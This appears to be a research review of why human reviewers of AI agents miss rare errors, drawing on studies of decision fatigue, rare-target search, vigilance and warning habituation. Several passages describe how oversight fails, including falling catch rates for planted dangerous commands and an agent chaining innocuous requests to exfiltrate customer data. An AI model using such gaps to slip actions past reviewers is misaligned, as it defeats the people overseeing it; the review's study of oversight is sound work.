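These tests are strong evidence against the idea that one demanding task noticeably drains a person's self-control. They are weaker evidence about a day of reviewing, because neither of Vohs and colleagues' procedures required people to make similar decisions for hours. The newer account, in which effort gradually becomes more burdensome, needs to be tested on people doing a full day's work.

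### Nurses at the start and end of a shift

Andersson and colleagues ran such a test at 1177 direct, a Swedish medical advice phone line. A specialist nurse talks to each caller and rates how soon they need to see someone, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". The work is repetitive but requires skill. In a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse handles about 21 calls, with less than five minutes between them on average.

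The researchers first used a pilot set of 203,100 judgements to find good points of comparison. They then fixed their hypotheses and methods, and the journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data. This prevented them from trying several analyses and choosing the one with the most interesting result. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. The four main tests each used only 2,779 to 9,648 of these calls, because most calls came at times that didn't allow a fair comparison.

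The first comparison uses the afternoon overlap between shifts, when some nurses are near the end of a morning shift and others have just arrived. In the new data, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about 35 minutes and taken four. Both groups take callers from the same queue in an essentially random order, so how tired a caller's nurse is is largely a matter of chance, and neither group gets sicker patients. The same nurses also work both kinds of shift on different days, so one group is unlikely to be simply more cautious than the other.

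The second comparison covered busy periods in which a nurse took at least five calls before a break of 8 to 40 minutes and at least five after it. These calls came close together, so the mix of patients should not have changed much.

Andersson and colleagues predicted that a tired nurse would more often choose her usual urgency rating for a given kind of complaint, such as chest pain, and would give higher ratings on average. If she hasn't asked enough questions to rule out a serious illness, sending the caller to a doctor quickly is the safe choice and saves her the effort of asking more.

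The table shows the results, with 95% credible intervals (the ranges that very probably contain the true values) in brackets. An odds ratio above 1 or a positive difference in urgency would be evidence of decision fatigue.

| Comparison | Choosing the usual rating (odds ratio) | Urgency rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
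| Before a break against after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

All four differences were small, and both break comparisons showed the opposite of what decision fatigue would produce. Tired nurses had slightly shorter calls in the shift comparison and slightly longer ones in the break comparison, so there was no consistent sign that they were rushing.

### What does a Bayes factor of 22 mean?

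A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In all four tests, the results were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had an effect in the predicted direction. The odds against decision fatigue also depend on how likely it seemed before the tests. A Bayes factor of 22 would move someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of it to about 2 to 1 against.

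The Bayes factor also depends on which effect sizes the rival hypothesis allows. Andersson and colleagues used a very wide range, with a standard deviation of 10, on a rating scale that runs only from 0 to 4. This puts much of the rival hypothesis's probability on impossibly large effects, so it predicts small effects badly and the Bayes factor easily favors no effect. The result for urgency in the shift comparison is the weakest and the most sensitive to this choice. If the rival hypothesis predicted effects of around 0.2 standard deviations or less, the published estimate and its standard error would give a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favor of fatigue, which is no real evidence either way. The break comparisons would still favor no effect by about 10 to 1.

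Before seeing the new data, Andersson and colleagues chose 0.2 standard deviations, or an odds ratio of 1.5, as the size of effect worth detecting. All four intervals in the table lie below those values. The study therefore gives good evidence against a moderate or large effect on these nurses' ratings, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

The study also didn't measure whether the nurses' urgency ratings were right. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, the average urgency would stay the same, and mistakes that moved away from a nurse's usual rating would hide any increase in defaulting to it. Andersson and colleagues had no direct measure of how tired the nurses felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, some of which may have been spent on paperwork. The nurses also used software that guides them through a caller's symptoms, which may have kept their questions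 consistent when they were tired.

### Why do other studies find an effect?

Healthcare research as a whole looks more favorable to decision fatigue. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Of the quantitative tests of the hypothesis, 45% showed a significant effect. If fatigue had no effect and every test were sound, only about 5% would do so by chance. Medical decisions therefore seem to change over the day, but the share of significant tests doesn't show how large the effects were or whether fatigue caused them.

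Time of day can be a misleading stand-in for fatigue. In Andersson and colleagues' data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at different hours, partly because ordinary clinics close in the evening, and the pattern almost disappeared when Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses taking calls at the same time. A researcher who looked only at the time of day could have published the rise as clear confirmation that fatigue affects nurses' judgement.

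Scheduling may explain other findings too. An earlier study by the same research group, *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024), covered 262,456 patient visits to 2,909 Australian general practitioners. The researchers predicted that doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) as the day went on, because agreeing to prescribe is easier than explaining a refusal. They expected doctors to prescribe fewer statins, which lower cholesterol, and fewer osteoporosis drugs, because doctors have to think of these preventive medicines themselves and persuade the patient.

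Three of the five predictions held. After 15 more patients, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic were about 9% higher, while the odds were 21% lower for statins and 25% lower for osteoporosis drugs. Opioid prescribing did not change significantly, and benzodiazepine prescribing fell instead of rising. A 9% increase in the odds would raise the average antibiotic prescribing rate from 12% to about 13%.

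The researchers predicted opposite changes for different drugs, and the three confirmed results also appeared in data from an earlier period, which strengthens the study. But patients were not assigned to appointments at random. Someone with a sudden infection may take whatever slot is left late in the day, while someone with a long-standing heart condition may book a morning visit weeks ahead. This would raise antibiotic prescriptions and lower statin prescriptions later in the day even if the doctors never got tired. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and several other characteristics, but not for the reason for the visit. The earlier data can't solve this problem, because patients probably booked appointments in much the same way then.

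In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) studied antibiotic prescribing in about two million visits to Israeli military clinics. They looked only at patients with a diagnosed infection of the nose, throat or upper airways, which limits how much the mix of patients could change during the day. They found no consistent trend. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of these patients at 8 in the morning and 8.8% at 4 in the afternoon. This is what we would expect if a changing mix of patients explained the Australian increase, although the two settings differ in many other ways. Referrals for spinal X-rays showed no consistent trend either.

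Gutman and colleagues still conclude that decision fatigue influences these doctors, mainly because the share of visits that ended in sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0% over the day. But they used only the time of day as a proxy for fatigue, and the share may have fallen because soldiers who wake up too ill to work go to the clinic first thing in the morning.

Gutman and colleagues' explanation also shows how flexible the hypothesis can be. They count refusing sick leave as the easy option for a tired doctor because it suits the army. In another workplace, a researcher could just as well argue that granting leave is easier because it avoids an argument with the patient. Researchers have attributed both more and fewer prescriptions to fatigue. In their review, Maier and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it poorly.

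Researchers can also choose among measures, which adds to the problem. If a team records five kinds of decision and can measure fatigue by the time of day, the number of cases so far or the time since the last break, it has 15 possible tests. If fatigue had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be about 54%. Real tests on the same data overlap, which lowers that figure. Very large samples create a separate problem, because even a trivial difference between morning and afternoon patients becomes statistically significant.

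Evidence from outside medicine is also mixed. Choudhury and Saravanan summarize a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. This is among the more useful findings for overseers because forecasts can be checked against the real earnings. However, the analysts chose the order themselves and dealt with important firms first, so they may have put less work into the later forecasts from the outset. Their review also covers a study of 39,157 decisions on whether to release defendants before trial, which found only small and inconsistent effects.

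### What about a person who reviews AI decisions all day?

None of these studies tested people reviewing the work of an AI system. The nurses are the best available comparison, and their results suggest that six hours of skilled decisions need not change a person's judgements much. But a nurse has to talk to the caller before giving a rating, so she can't avoid all the effort, whereas a developer at a permission prompt can skip it entirely by pressing a key. If fatigue works by making people less willing to put in effort, it should do more damage where the effort is so easy to skip, and the result for nurses may understate the effect on developers.

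Anthropic reported that the catch rate fell within coding sessions from about 17% to about 5%. Fatigue of the kind Andersson and colleagues looked for is unlikely to explain most of that fall, which corresponds to an odds ratio of almost 4. The highest odds ratio in the nurses' intervals is 1.20, which would lower a catch rate of 17% only to about 15%. The comparison is rough, because choosing a usual rating is different from missing a dangerous command. Still, the gap makes it more plausible that a long run of harmless prompts dulled the testers' attention through habituation or a vigilance decrement, neither of which requires the decisions to be hard.

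The distinction affects what an employer should do. If hard decisions wear reviewers out, shorter shifts and regular breaks should restore their catch rate. But the nurses' ratings barely differed before and after a break, so these studies give little reason to expect breaks alone to help much, although people may need them for other reasons. If the problem is that almost every item is harmless, a reviewer who returns from a break to the same queue may soon go back to approving items without reading them.

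A company whose reviewers work staggered shifts could test this directly by sending the same AI outputs, some with planted errors, at random to reviewers who have just started and reviewers who are about to finish. Unlike the study of nurses, the test would measure both how many errors each group catches and how many harmless items it stops.

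## What does a long run of harmless cases do to attention?

An airport screener may look through thousands of bags without finding a bomb, and a developer may approve hundreds of commands before seeing a dangerous one. Tiredness is the most obvious reason either of them might then let something dangerous through, but at least four other processes can cause the same mistake.

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps returning without consequence. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, which for an overseer is the system's error rate. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection during a continuous monitoring task. A reviewer may also check less because she has good reason to trust the system.

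The table sets out what each process predicts about the reviewer's catch rate.

| Process | After a break | After she catches an error | When the prompt changes its look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Partly recovers, then falls again | Rises for a while, because a prompt finally mattered | Rises until the new look is familiar |
| Low-prevalence effect | Stays low if errors are still rare | Rises briefly, then falls as harmless items pile up | Stays low |
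| Vigilance decrement | Recovers, then falls during the next session | Rises briefly, if at all | Changes little |
| Justified trust | Stays the same | Rises if the error makes her doubt the system | Stays the same |

These predictions follow from the definitions, and several processes can affect one person at once. An improvement after a caught error fits all four, so breaks and new designs are better tests. If neither helps, the likely cause is rarity or trust.

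### Why do people miss rare targets?

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment that makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. Twenty people each searched 1,400 images in about 80 minutes and could take a break after every 200. Half began with the images in which tools were common and half with those in which tools were rare, and the order made no systematic difference. The researchers also told participants how common the tools would be and warned them not to start answering "no" automatically. The table covers the ten participants who could not change their answers. The last column,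 d′, measures how well they could tell images with a tool from images without one, and is calculated from the other rates.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

The miss rate tripled, but d′ stayed the same, which means participants could tell the images apart just as well. They missed more because they needed more evidence before answering "yes", which also led them to raise fewer false alarms. The exact match in d′ is partly luck, because the lowest false-alarm rate is based on only about six false alarms.

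*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) also found that d′ didn't change with prevalence. As targets became rarer, people needed more evidence before calling an object a target and took less time to answer "no". Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that prevalence affects two separate settings: this evidence threshold and how long someone searches before giving up.

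Some of the misses may be hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff let the other ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 27% of the rarest tools. After corrections, it missed 10%, the same as when tools appeared in 10% of the images. Participants had evidently seen many of the tools but had already pressed "no". An undo button would be easy to add, but it doesn't always work. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the low-prevalence effect persisted even though people could correct their answers. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hasty responses explain misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

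### Does the mind wander when nothing turns up?

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analyzed data from 60 people who searched images online for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the images for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

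People missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered. Once a statistical model included mind wandering, adding target prevalence hardly improved its predictions. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect, because the models differed only slightly and because earlier research would otherwise be hard to explain.

Another reason for caution is that missing a target may have led people to report mind wandering, rather than mind wandering causing the miss. If long runs of empty images make the mind wander, people who rarely see a target should report more wandering whether or not the latest image contained one. The difference was clear only when the image had contained a target. Fleck and Mitroff's participants often noticed their own misses without feedback, so some of Dewis and colleagues' participants may have realized that they had just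 missed a T and concluded that they hadn't been concentrating.

### Do trained professionals make the same mistake?

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer.

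The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 weren't too faint to see. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With so few inserted cases, that difference could also be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether the radiologists became less able to recognize cancer or only raised their threshold.

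The study also cannot separate the effect of rarity from the other differences between a clinic and a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe a patient is real, which would make them miss fewer cancers in the clinic. But a false alarm in the clinic sends a woman for more tests, while one in the laboratory has no consequences for a patient. That could make radiologists more willing to flag a case in the laboratory even if cancer were equally common in both settings.

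A reasonable threshold for reporting a target can also lead people to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. If the laboratory rates held for 10,000 women of whom 30 had cancer, radiologists would find about five more cancers than at the clinic's rates and recall about 700 more healthy women. Many people would accept 130 needless recalls to find one more cancer, but few other misses are as serious as a missed cancer.

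Not every study finds the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* discusses laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence didn't change radiologists' overall ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones. A later analysis did find a change in their confidence ratings that would fit a higher threshold. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, but the task may have been too easy to produce an increase, since people made few errors overall.

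People sometimes respond to rarity by becoming stricter. In experiments on judging colored dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals, participants counted more ambiguous cases as members of a category once clear examples became rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, studies whether feedback explains why people miss rare targets in some tasks but broaden the category in others. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and their participants still missed rare tools. An overseer looking for something vague, such as unhelpful advice, might therefore react to rarity differently from one looking for a command that deletes files.

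The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players succeeded 92% of the time with items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of the time with 30 items that appeared in less than 0.15%. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognize, and players had little practice with them. Still, a reviewer who reliably catches common mistakes may be much worse at catching an unusual one.

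### Planted targets

If rarity causes misses, one remedy is to plant more targets. Airports already do this with threat image projection, which inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this raises the share of bags that appear to contain a threat and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Airports also use the results to measure each screener's performance.

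The best evidence that planting targets helps comes from laboratory experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes earlier experiments by Wolfe and others that tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

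Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared such bursts of practice with planted targets spread through the whole task. The 102 students in the study looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary images had a T. One group had a block of 50 practice images halfway through, half of them with a T. The other group had 50 extra images, each with a T, scattered at random among the 250 ordinary ones. After each extra image, participants saw whether it had contained a T and, if so, where.

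Both methods increased the share of ordinary targets that people found, and Becker and colleagues detected no difference between the two gains. The improvement was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.25 (in psychology, 0.14 is often considered large). False alarms stayed below 2.2%. With the extra images, people took an average of 2.99 seconds to correctly answer "no", compared with 2.76 seconds without them, which suggests that they searched a little more thoroughly.

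In later experiments in the paper, people searched for both Ts and Os, and planted targets helped mainly with the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at objects resembling the planted targets, but didn't inspect more objects overall or change their threshold. Planting dangerous delete commands might therefore do little to help a developer notice a leaked password.

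Another difficulty is the number of targets that must be planted. The scattered targets raised the share of images with a T from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue of 1,000 agent actions, of which 10 are dangerous, an employer would have to plant about 320 more. A smaller number might still help, but Becker and colleagues' main result doesn't show how much. They conclude that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, so feedback alone is unlikely to be a substitute.

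It is less clear how much planting cases improves the detection of real threats at work. Becker and colleagues say airports use threat image projection mainly for training and monitoring, and that a direct benefit is possible. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each image. Double screening also has a mixed record, and it requires a second reader for every case.

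Many other remedies have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect persisted when researchers imposed a delay before people could answer, showed them half of the objects at a time, or pointed out parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Filming participants improved detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses caused by rarity. These results are evidence against trying to make users careful by disabling a product's "approve" button for a few seconds.

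### Watching for a brief signal

British psychologist Norman Mackworth designed the classic test of vigilance in the 1940s, when radar operators had to watch screens for hours. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour than during it, but this increase did not occur when Mackworth alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests.

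*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* summarizes earlier findings that the decline in attention typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. It tends to start sooner when the task is difficult. Rotating people every two hours would therefore be too late to prevent most of the decline.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments soon disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays until someone answers it. Someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past, ready to interrupt, is in a situation much closer to that of Mackworth's participants. Rotation should help that person more than it helps a developer answering prompts. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, where the images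 also stayed on the screen, breaks did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

Researchers disagree about whether people become less able to detect signals during a long run of harmless cases. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that most studies have relied on the share of signals people catch, which can't settle the question without the false-alarm rate. In most vigilance tasks, people raise too few false alarms to measure that rate.

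Suppose a watcher at first catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 0.13% of harmless events. If her threshold for raising an alarm rises by half a standard deviation, she catches only 69% of signals and her false-alarm rate drops to 0.02%. Over 500 harmless events, the expected number of false alarms falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The experimenter would probably see one or none in each period, and might wrongly conclude that the watcher had become less able to tell signals from harmless events.

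*The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review of the field's first 75 years, describes how Thomson and colleagues tested this possibility. Participants watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which were easier to confuse with the targets and so produced more false alarms. When the researchers analyzed only the targets and these similar words, people's thresholds for responding rose over time but their sensitivity did not decline.

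*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another 2025 review, reports a similar argument that much of the decline reflects motivation and effort. If that is right, a monitor who seems tired may still be able to spot a problem but have become unwilling to report it. In September 2026, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek described the decline in *Advances in vigilance research* as one of psychology's most robust findings, but its cause as still a central problem.

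### Warnings people have seen before

Habituation should be strongest when the same warning keeps appearing and nothing happens. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured people's brain activity as they repeatedly viewed security warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and declined further after that. By itself, this drop is weak evidence of carelessness, because people may need less visual processing to recognize a familiar warning and could still think about whether to obey it.

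In a field experiment with permission warnings on mobile devices, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, found that people obeyed the warnings much less often by the end of three weeks. The decline was substantially slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and they still obeyed most of the time at the end. In their separate five-day experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings fell during the week but recovered at least partly between workdays. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that changing warnings kept their advantage over unchanging ones throughout five days.

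Changing a warning's design is the best-supported remedy for habituation, but it may help less with permission prompts. A phone warning can work if people notice it and choose the safe option, but a developer who notices a prompt still has to work out what the command will do. The command text already changes from one prompt to the next, so a new color or layout would only make people look at it, and perhaps only for a few weeks.

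Field data from web browsers suggest that people don't inevitably stop obeying warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. Some warned of malicious software or phishing (attempts to steal information by imitating a trusted site). Others were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify that its connection to a site is secure.

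| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked past |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | about 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | about 25% |
| Firefox, SSL | about 33% |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% |

The researchers suggested two explanations for the last figure, quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013). Users may have been ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome may have been showing too many invalid ones and possibly tiring people out. The browsers also had different users and designs, so we can't attribute the gap between them to habituation alone.

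Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and the share of people who followed the warning rose from 37% to 62%. This doesn't show that repetition had weakened the old warning, since a clearer design could also help people who had never seen an SSL warning before.

### When ignoring an alert is the right decision

Doctors who prescribe electronically get alerts when two drugs may interact dangerously. They override most of these alerts, and researchers have sometimes checked whether the overrides were right.

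*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in American primary care from 2009 to 2011. Clinicians overrode 60% of them, even though the alerts had been filtered to remove unimportant ones. The researchers assessed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate.

If the same proportion held for every clinician, about 19% of all the alerts were valid warnings that clinicians wrongly overrode. Since they accepted 40% of alerts, they would have heeded at most about two-thirds of the valid ones. The 60% override rate makes their performance look worse than it was, but some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

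A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the most severe category. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. The pharmacists may have missed some problems, but their reviews suggest most of the alerts were unnecessary. The system checked for interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about individual patients.

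Override rates can overstate how often physicians ignore alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. In 60% of the overrides, the physicians' stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. Many may have acted on the warning while keeping the prescription, although a busy physician could also give such a reason just to get past the alert.

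Where most alerts are false, correcting the alerts would be better than trying to make doctors more attentive, which would waste their time. At the teaching hospital, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the severe alerts, so a more precise rule for that combination could remove up to half of them. Developers' permission prompts may have the same problem if a few safe commands account for most of them.

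### What happens when people check AI output?

Most experiments on AI oversight, including those by Yan and by Dissanayake and colleagues, contain far more errors than everyday work does. People overseeing an agent that is wrong 1% of the time may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than participants caught in these experiments.

*EduPanel* (2026) has the same limitation. In its study, education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of those ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 55% of the errors that were off by four points on the rating scale, but only 29% of those off by two.

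Those averages give a d′ of about 1.1, well below that of Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who were looking for an obvious physical object. If rarer errors raised the experts' threshold as much as the drop from 10% to 2% prevalence raised that of Fleck and Mitroff's participants, the experts would catch about 30% of errors instead of 44%. Nobody has tested whether the effect carries over in this way, but the calculation illustrates how a further drop could hurt oversight when errors are hard to recognize and experts already miss more than half of them.

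The experts could also revise their own earlier ratings, and did so in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. It is more worrying that they revised no less often when the AI was wrong than that they revised rarely, because keeping one's own rating is often the best response to a wrong suggestion.

Anthropic's experiment planted one dangerous command per session, which is much closer to how rarely such commands appear in real use. The catch rate may have fallen because of habituation to the prompt, or because testers learned over the first 50 prompts that dangerous commands were rare. A vigilance decrement fits less well because each prompt waited for an answer. Anthropic could separate the first two explanations by changing the prompt's appearance for some testers halfway through. If their catch rate recovered, habituation would be the more likely cause.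 If it didn't, planting dangerous commands more often would be a better remedy to try than redesigning the prompt.

Better displays don't always make people more accurate at finding errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. When shown a long display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

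## Do higher stakes make reviewers more careful?

A reviewer often has less to lose from a bad approval than the people it affects. The case can also look more or less serious on her screen than it is for her or for them. For example, a command that wipes a customer database may be one short line among dozens of harmless ones. Harm to other people influences her decision only if she knows about it and cares, or if someone makes her face consequences for it too.

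*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the difference in stakes between a worker and her employer. Each has its own gain from a correct result and loss from a wrong one, but only the worker decides how hard to check. Her benefit from checking depends on how often the AI is wrong, how likely she is to find the error, and how much she personally gains by correcting it.

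With the paper's illustrative values, a worker of middling ability in the model checks hard enough to catch 58% of the AI's errors when it is wrong 35% of the time. As the AI improves, she checks less, and she stops checking once its error rate falls below about 6%. At an error rate of 5%, her employer would still want her to catch 60% of the errors. In this model, she stops because she has less to lose than her employer does, not because she is biased or tired.

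### Losses that no single prompt shows

Suppose each command that an agent proposes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage. The expected loss from approving one command is $10, which may not seem worth much thought. After 700 approvals, the expected loss is $7,000 and the chance of at least one accident is about 50%. A reviewer who knew that each approval carried an expected loss of $10 could put in the right amount of effort without knowing the total. But the prompt doesn't show this figure, and most people would find it hard to tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from no risk at all.

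Actions that are dangerous only in combination are harder to catch. An agent might ask to read a customer file, compress some files, and then connect to an outside server. Each request can be reasonable by itself, but together they send customer data out of the company. Someone might also approve 400 separate purchases of $20 and notice the $8,000 total only when the bill arrives. Reviewing each prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal either problem, because the reviewer would need to see what she had already approved.

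An action can also look riskier than it is. A command that deletes a whole folder looks alarming even if the folder holds only temporary files. Comparing how people review plans and permission prompts can't show whether higher stakes make them more careful, because the two differ in too many other ways. Testing that requires an experiment that changes only the stakes.

### Does more money lead to better judgement?

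Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), ran such an experiment with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two of a different kind with a bonus for a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to a standard bonus of about $1.30 or a large one of about $130, slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

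The questions were classic tests of biased reasoning. Some had a tempting wrong answer. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and that the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Others asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, which people overestimate because they ignore how rare cancer is. In a third kind, students chose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule was true. The mammogram and card problems came in both an abstract and a more intuitive version.

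Students with the large bonus spent 39% longer on each question, but their answers were hardly better.

| Question | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Probability of cancer or similar, abstract | 11% | 8% |
| Probability of cancer or similar, intuitive | 25% | 33% |
| Card problem, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Card problem, intuitive | 59% | 62% |

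Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and the large bonus did not noticeably reduce that number's influence on their estimates. Enke and colleagues could rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4 percentage points for the two abstract problems, but could not rule out improvements of 14 to 18 points for the intuitive versions.

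Enke and colleagues asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students trained in the field to predict these results. On average, they expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25% over the standard one, which was more than it did.

Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a hasty answer but doesn't teach them a method they don't know. Students who took a minute longer on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The same applies to reviewing. A developer who would recognize a dangerous delete command if she read it might catch more of them when more is at stake. If she can't see a script's contents or wouldn't understand them, a bigger bonus may only make her take longer to approve it.

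The experiment has an important limit as evidence about oversight, because it tested whether money improves people's reasoning once they are paying attention. Each student faced four questions in about an hour, and every one was obviously a problem to solve. An overseer often has to keep paying attention through hundreds of harmless items, and money could help more with that. The students also stood to win a bonus, whereas a reviewer may be more worried about losing her job.

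### Having to answer for mistakes

Holding a reviewer accountable can raise her stakes without raising her pay. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. People with this bias miss problems that the aid doesn't flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Participants showed less of it when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

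This is encouraging, but the effect depends on what people are held accountable for. The engineers whose chief technology officer told them to double their output had reason to worry about speed, and a reviewer in that position may reasonably approve code faster. Accountability also works only if mistakes are discovered. If a company traces one in ten missed errors to the reviewer who approved them, the reviewer's expected penalty is a tenth of what it would be if the company traced them all. If errors are also rare, a careless reviewer may go years without facing any consequences.

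### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua argues that people put in less effort when they have a better AI. In his model, a recruiter can follow the AI's advice or make the effort to investigate a candidate properly. Suppose a correct decision is worth ten times the effort of investigating. She then investigates only if, given the AI's advice, the candidate's chance of being good enough is between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so she investigates less and accepts more of its remaining mistakes. In theory, she could make worse decisions with a better AI than with a less accurate one.

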